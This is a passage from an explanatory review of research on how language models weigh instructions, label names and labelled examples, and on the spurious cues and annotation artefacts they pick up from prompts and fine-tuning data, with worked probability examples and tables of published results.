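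For comparison, De Wynter also trained decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and small neural networks, and reported the best of them for five tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The average is for the prompt that did best across the models. Because he deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 95%.

| Task | Average of the language models | Best language model | Best simple classifier |
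|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of zeros | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Find "abcabb" | 94 | 96 | 87 |
| Reversed string | 61 | 77 | 72 |
| Stack of symbols | 73 | 92 | 72 |
| Vending machine balance | 81 | 94 | 84 |

De Wynter writes that the simple classifiers beat the average language model on half of the tasks, though he reports their results for only five tasks, and they beat it on three. The best language model beat them on four of the five. The classifiers had 2,000 training examples, at least 20 times as many as any prompt contained, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method learns more from the same examples.

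The uneven results across tasks are better evidence for de Wynter's view that in-context learning is a weak form of learning. The models nearly solved the "abcabb" task but averaged only 63% at checking whether a sequence of moves leads out of a maze, although a simple machine that reads its input once from left to right can do both. The study excluded reasoning models and used no natural-language data, so it can't show how far a model relies on an instruction when it has already learned what the words in the texts mean. The abstract on Microsoft's page for the ICLR 2026 conference version is also milder than the one in the February 2026 revision. In the ICLR abstract, de Wynter calls in-context learning "an effective learning paradigm" with a limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks.

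### Why can examples outweigh an instruction?

De Wynter explains mathematically why nonsense and meaningful prompts converge. He treats the instruction and the examples as separate pieces of evidence, multiplies their probabilities, and concludes that a fixed instruction's contribution vanishes as the number of examples grows. Comparing two specific rules shows when this would happen.

Let $h_1$ be the shop's rule and $h_2$ the keyword shortcut. The prompt contains an instruction $p$ and labelled examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each rule given the prompt is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the prompt under that rule. If the instruction and the examples are independent once the rule is known, the probability of the prompt is a product with one factor for each of them. Dividing the result for $h_1$ by the result for $h_2$ and taking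 logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{P(h_1 \mid p, z_1, \dots, z_n)}{P(h_2 \mid p, z_1, \dots, z_n)} = \log\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)} + \log\frac{P(p \mid h_1)}{P(p \mid h_2)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(z_i \mid h_1)}{P(z_i \mid h_2)}$$

The first term on the right is the model's bias between the rules before it processes the prompt. The second compares how likely the instruction is under each rule. Adding examples changes neither term, but the sum can keep growing.

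Suppose the model has no initial preference and the instruction favours the shop's rule by 100 to 1. The people who labelled the tickets were inconsistent, so on average each example favours the shortcut by 1.1 to 1. After $n$ examples, the odds in favour of the shop's rule are $100 / 1.1^n$. The odds still slightly favour the shop's rule after 48 examples, but they favour the shortcut after 49, and by about 138 to 1 after 100.

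An average of 1.1 to 1 would in practice come from a few tickets that strongly favour the shortcut, not from small differences spread across all of them. Suppose that under either rule, each label has a 5% chance of being wrong. The label "refund" on a ticket such as "Where is my order?" then has probability 0.05 under the shop's rule, where it is a mistake, and 0.95 under the shortcut, where it is correct. That ticket favours the shortcut by 19 to 1. A net surplus of one such ticket in every 31 produces the average of 1.1 to 1. Two such tickets favour the shortcut by 361 to 1, which is enough to outweigh the instruction however few other tickets the prompt contains.

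If both rules fit every example equally well, as they do with the six original tickets, each term in the sum is zero, and the odds stay at 100 to 1 no matter how many such examples there are. Adding examples weakens an instruction only when the examples, taken together, fit a different rule better. When they fit the shop's rule better, adding more can compensate for a badly worded instruction.

The instruction term therefore does not vanish, contrary to how de Wynter puts it, but becomes small compared with the sum if the sum grows. A nonsense instruction is equally likely under both rules, so its term is zero, but enough informative examples will identify the right rule without it. His result with random words therefore can't distinguish a model that gives full weight to meaningful instructions from one that ignores them, because both would show the same convergence. Telling them apart requires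 a test in which the instruction and the examples disagree.

### Where do real models depart from this calculation?

Labelled examples are rarely independent. If one annotator believed that every message about an order belonged with the refunds team, 30 tickets labelled by that annotator repeat one misunderstanding, but a formula that treats the examples as independent counts it 30 times. Naive Bayes overcounts repeated words in the same way. A careful reader would discount the repetition, but a language model may not discount it by the right amount.

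The sum is also the same whatever order the examples are in, but sorting them by label sharply lowered accuracy in Bertsch and colleagues' tests. The formula doesn't depend on which text the model is about to classify, either. If a model works mainly by retrieving similar examples, a mislabelled ticket about a missing parcel will affect its answers for other missing parcels far more than its answer for a forgotten password. The model may then apply the shop's rule to one ticket and the shortcut to the next, without settling on either.

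*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) suggests that instructions and examples can also change each other's effect. The researchers told the model Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray ...". Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the substitute ("letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%. But when they inserted one ordinary sentence after the instruction, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", the model gave "mouse" the higher probability again. Without the instruction, inserted sentences had almost no effect.

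These results fit an interaction between the instruction and the inserted sentence but don't prove one. If evidence adds up as in the formula, the sentence should shift the log-odds of "letter" by the same amount with or without the instruction, but Goworek and Dubossarsky measured changes in probability. Without the instruction, that probability was already close to zero, so even a large further fall in the odds would hardly have shown. The results also come from a single model and concern the meanings of words, not labels for texts. They do show that an instruction can lose its effect after one sentence that isn't phrased as an instruction.

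In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested whether 13 models would follow an instruction when many examples in the conversation contradicted it. They told each model to behave in a certain way, such as answering in a particular language or always producing a specific word. They then filled the conversation with up to 50 answers that appeared to come from the model itself and followed a different pattern. The average rate of following the instruction, over 16 different instructions, ranged from 1% to 99% across models. These rates were largely unrelated to standard measures of capability.

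This is the clearest evidence that the question has no general answer. The formula would fit the result if models differed greatly in the weight they give to an instruction or to each contrary example, but it can't predict those weights. The experiment didn't involve classification, but it resembles few-shot prompts that present each labelled text as an earlier exchange with the model. Users of such prompts can't tell from a model's benchmark scores whether badly labelled examples will override the instruction.

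### Do models apply written definitions or react to label names?

An instruction can also conflict with what a model already associates with a label, even if the prompt contains no examples. In the formula, the second term then works against the first. Political scientists have studied this case because they classify texts with codebooks, documents that define each category and list its exceptions. Two codebooks can define the same word differently. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives the example of the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States and includes rallies in support of a person or cause. Another scheme, CAMEO, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest category. A model that relied only on the word "protest" would classify such a rally the same way for both projects, so its label would be wrong for one of them.

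Halterman and Keith designed several tests of whether models apply the definitions in a codebook. In one, they added a note to a category's definition saying that the category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the document. They tested the original and altered codebooks with both versions of the document. A model that follows the codebook should reject the category only when both changes are present. Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small open models, did poorly at getting all four combinations right.

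Two further tests changed the label names. One replaced them with neutral names such as "LABEL_1", and the other swapped them so that each name stood next to another category's definition. Performance fell in both tests, even though the prompt still contained every definition, so the models were evidently relying on the names as well as the definitions.

The individual errors look similar. In the codebook for party manifestos, the category for positive statements about welfare explicitly excludes education, but Mistral-7B proposed it for a sentence in favour of more education funding. It also labelled one news report "rally", apparently because that word occurred in the first sentence, although the event fitted the definition of a demonstration.

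One result suggests that definitions can even hurt performance. Halterman and Keith tested Mistral-7B on a codebook about political violence in Pakistan. Its F1 score was 0.53 with the full codebook text, 0.20 with only label names and one-sentence definitions, and 0.29 with label names alone. But both short prompts also lacked a closing reminder to answer with a label and nothing else. Removing that reminder from the full prompt lowered the score to 0.42, so badly formatted answers may explain some of the difference between the two short prompts.

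A larger test found that richer definitions clearly helped. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on classifying what one political actor did to another, using 15 labels. The distinctions are subtle. Announcing a hunger strike against the security forces counts as a threat, staging it as a protest, and ending it after negotiations as yielding. With label names alone, the average macro F1 was 0.457. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and a fuller codebook with worked examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. Labelled examples without the full definitions reached only 0.490.

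The definitions therefore gave the models information that the names didn't. But He and colleagues also found that many answers depended on details of the prompt that shouldn't have mattered. Reversing the order of the entries in the fuller codebook changed 21.2% of the predictions on 312 texts, although the names and definitions stayed the same. Accuracy barely moved, from 0.619 to 0.625, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. A researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed these changes, even though they might have altered a count of protests by country.

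He and colleagues then renamed the labels. With neutral names, the models kept much of their performance if they had the definitions (an F1 of 0.519 with the fuller codebook) but did badly with labelled examples alone (0.152). With swapped names, the score with the fuller codebook fell to 0.081. However, the altered prompts still contained some of the original names in the instruction and the definitions, and the swapped version also kept the original examples of how to answer, so a model that tried to follow the whole prompt would have found contradictory directions. This weakens the evidence that the models ignored the definitions and followed the familiar meanings of the names. The score with neutral names is more informative, since it shows that small models can work from definitions to a considerable extent when the names are uninformative.

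Fine-tuning on labelled data can bring a model's answers much closer to the coders'. Halterman and Keith fine-tuned Mistral-7B on nearly 21,000 texts about Pakistan, with the codebook included in every training prompt, and its F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.82. On the protest data, the gain was only 0.07. A higher score after fine-tuning means the model agrees with the coders more often, but it could have learned their habits from the labels and still make little use of the codebook's definitions.

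A missing definition causes a different problem. Halterman and Keith (2026) point out that human coders would ask what "protest" is supposed to cover, while a model can return plausible labels without a clear definition. Because the instruction doesn't indicate which project's definition to use, the labels depend on the model's prior preference. It is easy to mistake this for a model ignoring its instructions.

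### Do larger models and reasoning models follow instructions better?

Larger models seem to follow instructions better, though not reliably. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tested Qwen models of different sizes with instructions that conflicted with the usual way of doing a task. Small models often did the usual task well and ignored the instruction. Larger models generally followed it more often, but not on every task or dataset. If the test had compared the answers only with the standard labels, a model that ignored the instruction would have looked accurate. Wei and colleagues found something similar with reversed labels, where the new rule came from examples instead of an instruction. Camassa and Shiller's results are a reason not to extend this to all conflicts, since capability did little to predict which models would stick to an instruction.

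There is less evidence about reasoning. De Wynter left out models with built-in reasoning because he couldn't control the steps they generate. He expects them to do better on his tasks but to remain uneven across tasks and sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. He and colleagues asked their four small models to work through the codebook step by step, which is a weaker test than using a model trained to reason. With neutral label names, F1 rose from 0.519 to 0.625. With swapped names, it rose from 0.081 to 0.152, but the models often reasoned step by step and then gave the original label anyway. On the main test, the same prompts lowered macro F1 from 0.633 to 0.477.

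## What shortcuts do models take from examples in a prompt?

A language model can pick up a shortcut from a few examples. In experiments where a meaningless phrase always came with one label, some models gave that label to new texts containing the phrase, whatever the texts meant. The better models usually still classified most texts by their meaning. Counterexamples, in which the phrase comes with a different label, weaken a shortcut less than one might expect.

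### Planting a cue

Suppose the three refund tickets in the shop's prompt all end with "Sent from my phone", and the other three don't. A new ticket reads "How do I change my password? Sent from my phone." A model that applies the shop's rule labels it "not refund", while a model that relies on the phrase labels it "refund".

Researchers create this situation on purpose by adding an irrelevant cue to demonstrations that share one label. They then add the same cue to test texts with a different label and measure how far accuracy falls.

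In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment on two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT, Meta's family of open models. Each prompt had four demonstrations, and most of the tasks were about sentiment. The cues included pairs of letters, symbols, common and rare words, the sentence "This is a shortcut." and the style of Shakespeare or the Bible. The table shows accuracy on two of the four datasets before and after the cue was added to the test texts.

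| Model | Film reviews, no cue | Word cue | Sentence cue | Product reviews, no cue | Word cue | Sentence cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 50.2 | 50.0 | 46.1 | 52.4 | 50.4 | 9.9 |
| GPT-2 large | 63.3 | 12.2 | 15.2 | 60.0 | 51.5 | 10.4 |
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1 | 84.3 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 82.3 | 40.3 |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1 | 85.3 | 58.8 | 89.3 | 85.5 | 30.7 |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.5 | 85.0 | 69.9 | 89.0 | 83.6 | 39.8 |
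| OPT-13B | 96.0 | 75.4 | 62.3 | 92.3 | 67.9 | 57.7 |

Adding a single cue word to both the demonstrations and the test texts lowered GPT-2 large's accuracy on film reviews from 63% to 12%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Two controls suggest that the link between cue and label caused most of the drop. Accuracy changed by at most 6.4 points when the cue was only in the demonstrations, and by less than four when it was only in the test texts.

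Tang and colleagues also conclude that larger models rely more on cues, but their evidence is uneven. Across all four datasets, OPT-13B lost more accuracy than OPT-1.3B in six of eight comparisons, but no comparison showed the loss rising with every increase in model size. With the sentence cue on product reviews, OPT-13B lost the least of all. The smaller GPT-2 lost only about one point on average with the word cue, compared with 34 for the larger one, but its accuracy was no better than guessing even without the cue. They also report the trend on a different kind of task, finding a film director's name or a departure date in a sentence, but OPT-13B lost less than OPT-1.3B in all four comparisons there.

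The cue reduced accuracy most at the end of the text and least at a random position, and repeating it made the drop larger. Choosing the demonstrations that gave the best accuracy on ordinary texts did not reduce the drop, which is a practical problem because people often choose demonstrations that way.

### Being swayed by a cue and preferring it

Si and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 demonstrations in which sentiment predicted the label as well as a second feature did, such as the review's length, its final punctuation mark or whether it contained the word "food". When the two features disagreed at test time, both versions' predictions followed sentiment far more often.

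The two results are compatible because the experiments measure different things on similar data. With the sentence cue, OPT-13B's accuracy on film reviews fell from 96% to 62%. Tang and colleagues count this as a 34-point drop, which shows that the cue can sway the model. But the cue conflicts with the sentiment in every test text in that condition, so the model followed the sentiment on 62% of texts and the cue on 38%. By Si and colleagues' measure, that is a preference for sentiment. A model can therefore be vulnerable to a cue and still follow the meaning of the text more often. GPT-2 large relied on the cue by both measures.

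The models also did not favor meaning on every task. On tasks with pairs of sentences, the original GPT-3 tended to use the surface feature. When the label could depend on either whether one sentence followed from the other or whether they shared words, it went by shared words 69.5% of the time. A later version, trained to follow instructions, did so 39.2% of the time. Si and colleagues suggest that this training may have included similar tasks. When comments could be labeled by toxicity or by another feature, such as the religion or gender they mentioned, neither version clearly favored toxicity.

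### What can serve as a cue?

A planted sentence such as "This is a shortcut." is easy to spot, but subtler cues are more likely to occur by accident. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) sorts these cues into three classes and seven types. Its experiments use fine-tuned models, so the results concern shortcuts stored in a model's weights, but the same cues can appear in a prompt. The table applies the paper's types to the shop's tickets.

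| Class | Type | How it might appear in the shop's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Single term | Only refund tickets contain "honestly" |
| Occurrence | Synonyms | Refund tickets contain "honestly", "frankly" or "to be honest" |
| Occurrence | Category | Refund tickets name a country and other tickets name a city |
| Style | Register | Refund tickets are formal and other tickets are casual |
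| Style | Author | One employee typed up all the refund tickets |
| Concept | Occurrence | Refund tickets discuss delivery and other tickets discuss the app |
| Concept | Correlation | Customers who want refunds also criticise the courier, while others praise it |

A search for suspicious words would catch the first type but could easily miss the rest. No single word identifies a formal style, and customers can complain about delivery without using the word "delivery".

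Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, tested whether a concept can act as a cue in a prompt. If all the reviews that mention food in the prompt are positive, a model might be too generous to a review that criticises a "Thai steak", although those words appear in none of the demonstrations. Their measure compares accuracy on texts that mention a concept $c$ with accuracy on texts that don't, separately for positive and negative texts:

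$$\text{Bias}(c) = (A_{+,c} - A_{+,\neg c}) - (A_{-,c} - A_{-,\neg c})$$

Here $A_{+,c}$ is the model's accuracy on positive texts that mention the concept, $A_{-,\neg c}$ is its accuracy on negative texts that don't, and so on. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of both positive and negative reviews that don't mention food. Among reviews that do, it gets 95% of the positive ones and 85% of the negative ones right. Its bias is 5 − (−5) = 10 points. If each group has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the model's accuracy is 90% in both groups, so accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the bias.

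Each prompt gave GPT-3.5 eight demonstrations. In the biased prompts, the four texts that mentioned a given concept all had one sentiment and the four that didn't had the other. In the balanced prompts, the concept and the sentiment were unrelated. Switching from a balanced to a biased prompt changed the bias by at most 3.6 points for any of 12 concepts in four sets of reviews, and for at least three concepts the bias moved opposite to the expected direction. This effect is much weaker than the drops that Tang and colleagues measured. But GPT-3.5 was more capable than GPT-2 or OPT, and the concepts had no fixed position in the text, so the comparison can't show whether concepts are weaker cues than phrases.

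Some bias was present even with balanced prompts, reaching 11.6 points for shoe reviews that mentioned style. The demonstrations can't have caused this, so either the model already associated such reviews with high ratings or the reviews differed in other ways.

### Shortcuts that a model brings to the prompt

Yuan and colleagues study associations of this second kind. In their test collection, Shortcut Suite, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers put cues in the test sentences, not the demonstrations, and check whether the model already associates them with an answer. Three of the six cues involve a second sentence that reuses parts of the first. In the "constituent" set, for example, "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" contains the complete clause "the student waited" but doesn't imply it. The other three cues are negation words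 in a pointless addition such as "and green is not red", repeated filler such as "and red is red", and Biblical style.

Accuracy fell by more than 40 points in some cases. With three ordinary examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 61.7% on standard sentence pairs but 9.3% on constituent pairs where the second sentence didn't follow. The full results for this model suggest that the explanation is more complicated than reliance on a shortcut.

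| Cue | Does the second sentence follow? | No examples | Ordinary examples | Examples from the same test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | yes | 69.5 | 93.3 | 86.3 |
| Lexical overlap | no | 83.8 | 38.7 | 90.3 |
| Subsequence | yes | 58.6 | 91.3 | 81.7 |
| Subsequence | no | 58.3 | 23.3 | 56.3 |
| Constituent | yes | 67.5 | 96.7 | 82.3 |
| Constituent | no | 40.2 | 9.3 | 35.0 |

The ordinary examples made the model answer "yes" far more often, which raised its accuracy on one half of each test and lowered it on the other. Average accuracy over both halves hardly changed on the constituent pairs (54% without examples and 53% with them) but fell from 77% to 66% on lexical overlap.

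Averaged over both answers, examples from the same test set beat the prompt without examples on all three cues, by 5 to 12 points. Unlike the ordinary examples, they can include pairs that share their words but have different answers, so they show the model that shared words don't determine the answer. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even these examples leave the model worse off than no examples, which is true of the "no" answers on two of the three cues.

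With ordinary examples, ChatGLM3-6B scored 100% on the "yes" pairs and 0% on the "no" pairs for all three cues. It scored only 35.6% on standard pairs, about what it would get by always giving the same one of three answers. It was probably saying "yes" to nearly everything, in which case the cue made no difference. Llama 2 70B had almost the same scores on the pairs with shared words, but it scored 57.8% on the standard pairs. It was therefore not just repeating one answer, which makes its results better evidence of a shortcut.

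Within the Llama 2 family, larger models did worse on the "no" pairs when the prompt included examples. On the constituent set, accuracy on these pairs fell from 33% to 12% to 2% as model size rose from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-4, however, got 92% of the same pairs right with examples, up from 80% without them.

### Hindsight neglect

A task called hindsight neglect may help to explain why larger models sometimes look worse and sometimes better. It comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest launched in 2022 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds and what happened. Under the intended rule, only the odds count. Suppose Ann had a 90% chance of losing £100 and a 10% chance of winning £20. Her average result in pounds is

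$$0.9 \times (-100) + 0.1 \times 20 = -88$$

so she was wrong to take the bet, even if she won.

In the demonstrations, every bad bet loses and every good bet wins. The labels are all correct, but they would also be correct if the rule were that a bet is right when it pays off. The test questions then pair bad bets with wins and good bets with losses, so the two rules give different answers. This follows the design Si and colleagues describe, in which ambiguous demonstrations are followed by a test that separates the rules, with an intended rule that is harder than the alternative.

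Larger models tended to do worse on this task until GPT-4, which reversed the trend and answered almost every question correctly, according to OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023). One possible explanation is that the smallest models pick up neither rule and answer at random. Somewhat larger ones pick up the link between winning and "right", which lowers their accuracy on the test. The largest can also work out the odds, and they treat a question about a decision as a question about the odds, which it normally is. Accuracy would then fall with size before rising again. If so, Tang and colleagues may have tested models only in the range where accuracy falls, since their largest had 13 billion weights. This would also fit the contrast between Llama 2 and GPT-4.

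### Does reasoning make shortcuts less likely?

Asking a model to reason step by step should help if the intended rule takes some working out. In Yuan and colleagues' tests without examples, it raised GPT-4's accuracy on the "no" pairs in the constituent set from 80% to 94% and barely changed its accuracy on the "yes" pairs. Step-by-step reasoning made Llama 2 13B say "yes" less often but didn't make it more accurate overall. Its accuracy rose from 1% to 42% on the "no" pairs and fell from 96% to 54% on the "yes" pairs, so its average stayed at about 48%.

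Longer reasoning can make models perform worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, on tasks designed to expose this effect. One task was to predict students' grades from several features. When the prompt contained no examples, longer reasoning shifted models from reasonable assumptions to plausible but wrong features.

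Adding examples to the prompt largely corrected this. The error of eight of the nine models then stayed about the same however long they reasoned, probably because real examples show which features go with high grades, so a model doesn't have to guess. Examples therefore helped to remove a false association here, although they created one in Tang and colleagues' experiment. Models predict a number instead of a label in the grades task, but the same difference should matter in classification.

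Gema and colleagues also hid simple questions among irrelevant details. A prompt might begin "You have an apple and an orange", continue with statements about probability, and end by asking how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85 to 90% as its reasoning grew longer. That reasoning included attempts to use every piece of information in the prompt. A classifier could make the same mistake with a long customer email.

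It is less clear whether longer reasoning caused DeepSeek R1's errors. Gema and colleagues collected five answers to each question and compared them by length. With five irrelevant statements in the prompt, R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. This drop didn't appear when they set the amount of reasoning themselves. R1 may have written more when its reasoning had already gone wrong.

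Longer reasoning did little harm on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, even though accuracy on them had fallen as models got larger. Larger models and longer reasoning can therefore fail in different ways, so the effects of model size and reasoning length need to be tested separately.

The models in that study date from 2025, and Tang, Si and their colleagues used models several generations older. Some newer models may still have the problem. In Camassa and Shiller's 2026 experiment, models differed widely in whether repeated examples could override an instruction, though the experiment didn't test cues that happen to accompany a label.

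### Do more demonstrations strengthen a shortcut?

The effect of adding demonstrations should depend on which ones are added. By the log-odds calculation in the previous section, more refund tickets that end with "Sent from my phone" should make no difference, because both the intended rule and the shortcut fit them. A ticket that ends with the same phrase but asks about a password should be strong evidence against the shortcut.

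Few of these studies vary the number of demonstrations directly. When Tang and colleagues increased it from two to eight, with the cue always on the same side, the drop in accuracy became smaller. OPT-13B was a partial exception, as its accuracy dropped most with four demonstrations. In another test with eight demonstrations, a cue that appeared in only one did more harm than a cue that appeared in four. Neither result suggests that repeating a cue strengthens the shortcut.

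The drop may shrink because extra examples make the task clearer. The model may also be retrieving similar examples, as Bertsch and colleagues' results suggest. With more examples, the prompt is more likely to contain a password ticket that the model can match to a new one, and a shared phrase at the end may then matter less. But if every extra example has the same phrase and label, the model also has more matches for the phrase. Eight demonstrations are too few to tell what would happen in a prompt with hundreds.

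Si and colleagues tested counterexamples by changing eight of their 16 demonstrations to fit only the feature the user wanted. The table shows how often the instruction-trained GPT-3 used that feature on pairs of sentences. It usually tended to judge whether one sentence followed from the other.

| Feature the user wanted | Ambiguous examples (%) | Half counterexamples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 28.7 | 66.0 |
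| Government text or telephone call | 39.5 | 85.4 |
| Length of the second sentence | 27.3 | 40.1 |
| Negation word in the second sentence | 34.7 | 35.4 |
| Words shared by the two sentences | 39.2 | 51.9 |

Counterexamples worked well when the user wanted to sort by the type of text, but when the user wanted to sort by a surface feature, the model still followed that feature only about half the time or less. If 5% of labels are wrong, as assumed earlier, each counterexample favours the intended feature by 19 to 1, and eight favour it by about 17 billion to 1. The model relied on this evidence far less than the calculation implies it should.

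Counterexamples also had a moderate effect when the user wanted the dataset's standard label instead of the alternative. On average across the tasks other than sentiment, they raised the share of answers that followed the standard label from 59% to 69% for this model and from 40% to 52% for the original GPT-3.

How much a model learns from counterexamples may depend on its training. For *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch to classify new inputs using labelled examples in the context. Most of their tests used photographs. In one, the model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 90% of the birds in each class appeared against the expected background of water or land. A context of 512 examples therefore included about 51 counterexamples, such as a waterbird on land.

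With ordinary training, the model ignored the examples. Its accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was essentially the same with 512 examples as with two. Because the task never changed during training, the model had stored it in its weights. The researchers then shuffled the numbers that represent each photograph, using a new order for every training sequence, so that the model had to learn the task from the examples each time. Accuracy improved, but it was still about five points lower on the hardest combination than on the typical ones. When they made the background easier to detect, ordinary training did much worse than a method designed to keep the model from using the shortcut.

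In that method, the background still predicted the label in the examples but not in the questions the model had to answer, so relying on the background led to mistakes during training. In ordinary training, the examples and questions share the same pattern, so the shortcut usually gives the right answer and training does little to discourage it. The new method also improved results on a text task in which words such as "never" often accompany a contradiction.

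But the model had mostly learned to ignore one background cue. When Harutyunyan and colleagues tested it on the version with the stronger background signal, it classified every typical bird correctly and every exception incorrectly. Another model, trained on many artificial tasks with different cues, coped with the original bird photographs without having trained on them. It also failed on the version with the stronger signal, even with hundreds of examples in the context.

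## What shortcuts do models take from fine-tuning data?

Fine-tuned models can learn shortcuts from thousands of training texts, just as prompted models can from a handful of demonstrations. Many of these shortcuts come from the habits of the people who wrote or collected the texts, and more data from the same people will contain the same habits. A pattern in the training data doesn't always affect the model, though, and some models need relatively few counterexamples to learn that a shortcut can fail.

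### Predicting the label from half of the input

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). Researchers built the SNLI dataset in 2015 by showing crowd workers a photo caption and asking them to write one sentence that had to be true given the caption (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that had to be false (contradiction). MultiNLI, or MNLI, followed in 2018 with texts from several genres. The correct label depends on how the two sentences relate, so a classifier that reads only the hypothesis should do little better than guessing.

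In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

The clues came from the workers' habits. To write a contradiction, they often used a negative word such as "nobody", or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write an entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write a neutral sentence, they often added a reason or purpose, which made the sentence longer. Half of all hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral. Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artefacts.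 The workers' instructions may have caused some of them. The instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailment, and both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI.

SNLI still contains the same clues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main contradiction features of its hypothesis-only model. Having a language model write the data doesn't avoid the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on pairs written by language models. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences did much better on other language models' sentences than on SNLI, so sentences from different language models may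 share clues of their own.

Gururangan and colleagues also tested three models that read both sentences. They called a test pair "easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" otherwise. The best of the three models, DIIN, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on artefacts, but the gap is only moderate evidence of this, because the hard pairs may be harder for other reasons. A model that copied the hypothesis-only classifier would score 0% on the hard pairs, so DIIN must have made considerable use of the premise.

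### A test on which the shortcut fails

HANS, a disambiguating test from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), gives clearer evidence. It covers the three kinds of word reuse that Yuan and colleagues later tested in prompted models. For each kind, the shortcut is to answer "yes". The table also shows how many MNLI training pairs support or contradict each shortcut. Each row's counts include those of the rows below it.

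| Shortcut | A pair on which it fails | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second sentence uses only words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 2,158 | 261 |
| It is an unbroken stretch of the first | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 1,274 | 72 |
| It is a complete grammatical unit of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 1,004 | 58 |

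HANS contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates. The shortcuts give the right answer on half of them and the wrong answer on the rest. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, and BERT scored 84.1% on the MNLI test set. On HANS, all four models almost always got the "yes" pairs right, but they mostly scored below 10% on the "no" pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

People found HANS difficult too, but they made different mistakes. Crowd workers scored 75% on the "yes" pairs and 77% on the "no" pairs, so they were not answering "yes" whenever the words matched.

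BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". An earlier study had found that BERT does well on grammar tests that require it to tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore argue that BERT had the necessary information, but that training on MNLI did too little to make BERT use it. Even the 261 MNLI pairs that contradicted the word-overlap shortcut were weak evidence against it, because in 133 of them the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those pairs by keeping the shortcut and adding an exception for negation.

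To test whether the models could learn the distinction, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new HANS-like pairs to MNLI's 392,702 training pairs. The retrained models generally did very well on HANS. But when the researchers left some sentence types out of the added pairs, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences for which the answer was "yes". The added pairs still included many passives for which the answer was "no", so BERT had probably replaced its earlier shortcut with a new one, which was to answer "no" to any passive.

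### Why doesn't more data of the same kind help?

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from overfitted rules, which work on the training examples but fail on new examples from the same source. A shortcut works on those new examples too, so more examples from the same source don't expose it. In one of their examples, a network was trained to tell pictures of stars and moons apart. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the network learned the positions instead of the shapes.

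Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, make a similar argument mathematically. Take a sentiment task with two labels, and suppose that a word such as "amazing" should reveal nothing about the label by itself, because a reviewer can also write "amazing" sarcastically or after "not". Among unbiased texts that contain the word, half would then be positive. Now suppose that whoever collects the texts keeps every positive one but discards a negative one with probability $r$ if it contains the word. For each positive text with the word, $1-r$ negative ones remain on average, so the share of positive texts is

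$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

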